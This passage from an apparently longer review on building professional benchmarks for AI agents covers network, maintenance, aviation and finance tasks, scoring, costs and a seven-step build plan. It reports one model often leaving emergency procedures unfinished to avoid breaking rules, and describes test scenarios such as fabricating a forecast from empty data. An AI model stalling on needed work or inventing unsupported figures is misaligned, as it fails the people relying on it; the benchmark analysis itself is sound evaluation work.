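| Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 34.9% | 26.8% | 32.4% | 14.5% |
| Hermes Agent with Qwen3.7 Max | 25.4% | 35.0% | 40.7% | 20.3% |
| Hermes Agent with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.5% | 41.1% | 26.9% | 21.5% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that agents often reach a correct answer without the evidence an operator would need before acting on it. Evidence is worth scoring because a lucky diagnosis could lead someone to restart the wrong router. But Codex got 88% of the routes exactly right while running little more than half of the commands that the experts considered necessary. Yan and colleagues tried to design tasks with only one way to gather the evidence, but Codex's results suggest that there were other ways, which the score doesn't count.

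### Industrial maintenance: finding the records

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers machinery maintenance, mainly for the cooling equipment of a data centre. The IBM-led team spent 18 months writing 141 scenarios with reliability engineers. The benchmark's data include 2.3 million sensor readings, 4,200 work orders from 11 years and 53 records of how parts fail. By May 2026 the benchmark had grown to 467 scenarios, according to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026).

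In one scenario, an agent is asked to predict a chiller's energy use for a particular week. The sensor shows zero power for the preceding days because the machine was off. The agent should report that the data can't support a forecast, and it fails if it produces a plausible number instead. An engineer could easily meet this situation at work, but someone writing questions from a textbook would probably not think of it.

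A model grader gives each attempt three marks: whether the agent completed the task, retrieved the right data and verified its result. Patel and colleagues also use ROUGE to compare the agent's plan with an expert's, so a sound plan worded differently can lose marks.

Few other teams could do the same with public data. Patel and colleagues found that only one of the 135 public industrial datasets in a catalogue had work orders or similar context. Sensor readings are easy to find, but they don't show what a technician decided to do about them.

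### What a field needs

The rule about using real work tasks applies only where the work products are digital, and fewer office tasks meet this condition than one might expect. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet review 2,058 core tasks in business, management and computing jobs. The model judged that 149 of them (7%) could be tested with a practical exam using only text and no other software. Agents with files and tools can attempt many more, but the benchmark team must supply those files and tools.

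A benchmark in a new field also needs records that can be shared. Aircraft handbooks are public, so Yuan and colleagues could build emergencies from them. Past faults, patient files and loan applications usually belong to someone. For FinEvo-Bench, Deng and colleagues checked the permissions for each case before using it, then removed names and sensitive details while keeping the figures, dates and order of events consistent. Changing a borrower's revenue but not its tax bill, for example, would have introduced an error that a careful analyst would notice.

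Scoring more than accuracy requires some agreement on what good work is. In an aircraft emergency, the handbook defines it. Patel and colleagues drew on international standards for managing equipment, but some of their scenarios concern whether rising repair bills justify replacing a machine, and two competent engineers might disagree. For such questions, a field needs something like GAUGE's ranges of professional practice.

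Expert review requires enough qualified people, including some who did not write the tasks, and the money to pay them. A small specialty may struggle to match CTBench's 15 senior engineers, and if everyone qualified trained at the same few companies, their agreement may reflect shared habits.

### Local rules and languages

A correct answer in one country can be wrong in another. In Pre-Flight, models failed 53.0% of the questions on US regulations and 23.5% of those on international rules. Brooker and Hughes suggest that the international material is more widely published, and some of the US answers may still be wrong. The right answer can even depend on which airport's manual applies, as in the cone question.

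The correct procedure can also depend on the equipment. When a Piper's engine catches fire, its handbook requires the pilot to open the cowl flap, which lets air through the engine compartment. Three of the four models that Yuan and colleagues studied in detail closed the flap in some runs, reasoning that this would starve the fire of oxygen. A task should therefore name the jurisdiction, the manual and its version. Otherwise, a low score could reflect either ignorance of the rules or a reasonable but wrong guess about which rules apply.

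A translated benchmark still tests foreign regulations, so teams outside the US have often built their own. *CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) combines Chinese and English material on aircraft maintenance, including licence exams, manuals and real fault cases. *TelcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tests telecoms agents in more than one language.

CAMB counts a translation as correct if its BLEU score is above 0.05. BLEU measures how much wording a translation shares with a reference, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a translation with almost nothing in common with the reference could pass. In maintenance, mistranslating a single "not" could matter more than how many words match. A better test would be to have a bilingual mechanic check a list of critical terms and instructions.

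### Errors that endanger lives

A gate such as AeroCopilotBench's matters most where mistakes can kill, but a rule against dangerous acts also rewards doing nothing. Gemini 3.5 Flash broke a safety constraint in only about one of its 219 runs, but in 40.2% of them it broke no rule and left the procedure unfinished. Yuan and colleagues label such runs "safe but incomplete", though an unfinished procedure isn't safe when an engine is on fire.

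A benchmark of this size is also too small to show that a model is fit for safety-critical work, though it can rule a model out. Yuan and colleagues say the same about their own results. Even if a model had broken no constraints in 219 independent runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as 1.4%, or one run in 73. Repeated runs of the same tasks are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

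Physical work limits what a benchmark can claim in a different way. AssetOpsBench tests whether an agent can diagnose a faulty chiller, but it doesn't test the repair. A simulator lets a benchmark cover more of the work if the important actions are operating switches and changing settings, as in the cockpit. For most repair, building and farm work, a benchmark can test only the planning, diagnosis and paperwork, and its name and claims should reflect that.

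### What building one costs

FinEvo-Bench is one of the few projects to report how many hours it took. It took 1,200 person-hours, or 60 for each of its 20 business scenes, which are recurring jobs such as working out an insurance payout. The team spent this time choosing cases, removing identifying details, assembling 775 input files, writing reference answers and rubrics, and having experts review one another's work. At an illustrative $100 an hour, this would cost $120,000, or $6,000 per scene.

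Sharing one rubric among the six cases in a scene saved much of this work. One expert drafted the rubric, and another tested whether it fit all six cases. This works only when the cases follow the same procedure.

A team should also expect to discard some tasks. At a rate similar to CTBench's, it would need about 150 candidates to end up with 100. AssetOpsBench's 18 months suggest that getting time with busy engineers can take longer than writing the tasks.

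The cheapest alternative is to have a model do everything. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler had a single model write each exam, invent the materials, produce the answer key and write the program that marks it. They rejected an exam if the key still scored below 99% after repeated attempts. Passing this check shows that the key and the program agree, but the model could have made the same mistake in both. The leading models had median scores of 65% to 79%. Without experts to check the exams, nobody can tell how much of the 21 to 35 point shortfall is due to flawed exams. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler acknowledge that considerable validation work remains.

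### An order of work for a small team

A small team can't do everything that CTBench did, but it can choose which parts to simplify or skip. The order of the steps matters, because a mistake in an early step is hard to correct later.

1. Choose one work product, one jurisdiction and one decision that the score should inform, such as whether to let a model draft maintenance reports. A quiz made from manuals is the cheap substitute. It measures knowledge, which in AeroCopilotBench was a poor guide to action.

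2. Collect past cases and get permission to use them. If no one will release any, the team can simulate them, as *OfficeTown* does with 23 invented organisations whose model-driven staff delegate work and accumulate files. Simulated records lack the faults that nobody thought to invent, such as a sensor that reads zero because the machine is off.

3. Have two experts complete five or six of the tasks separately before anyone writes the scoring, to see whether one reference answer is enough. With only one expert, the team can't distinguish a model's error from a difference of opinion.

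4. Write the scoring. Use a program for facts with one right answer, a gate for the few errors that no one would accept, and a shared rubric for the rest. A model can draft the rubric for experts to edit, as in *OfficeTown*, but editors notice a wrong criterion more easily than a missing one.

5. Test the benchmark before testing any models. An empty submission should score zero and a correct solution should get full marks, which are the two checks that Yuan and colleagues automated. An expert who has not seen the answers should then solve every task. If the team can afford this for only some tasks, it should start with those where several models agree against the key. Wrong answers that the models share will remain.

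6. Have experts grade a sample of the models' work without knowing which model produced it. Blinded pairwise comparison is usually the quicker way to do this. A model grader can do the rest if it agrees with the experts on the sample. Relying on the model grader from the start saves the most money and leaves its biases unmeasured.

7. Run each task at least three times, report an interval and keep some tasks private. At ten hours per task, a team with 300 hours gets 30 tasks. A model that passes half of them has an interval of about ±18 points with one attempt per task, and repeats narrow it only a little. That is enough to tell whether a model is nearly ready or nowhere close, but not to choose between two good ones.
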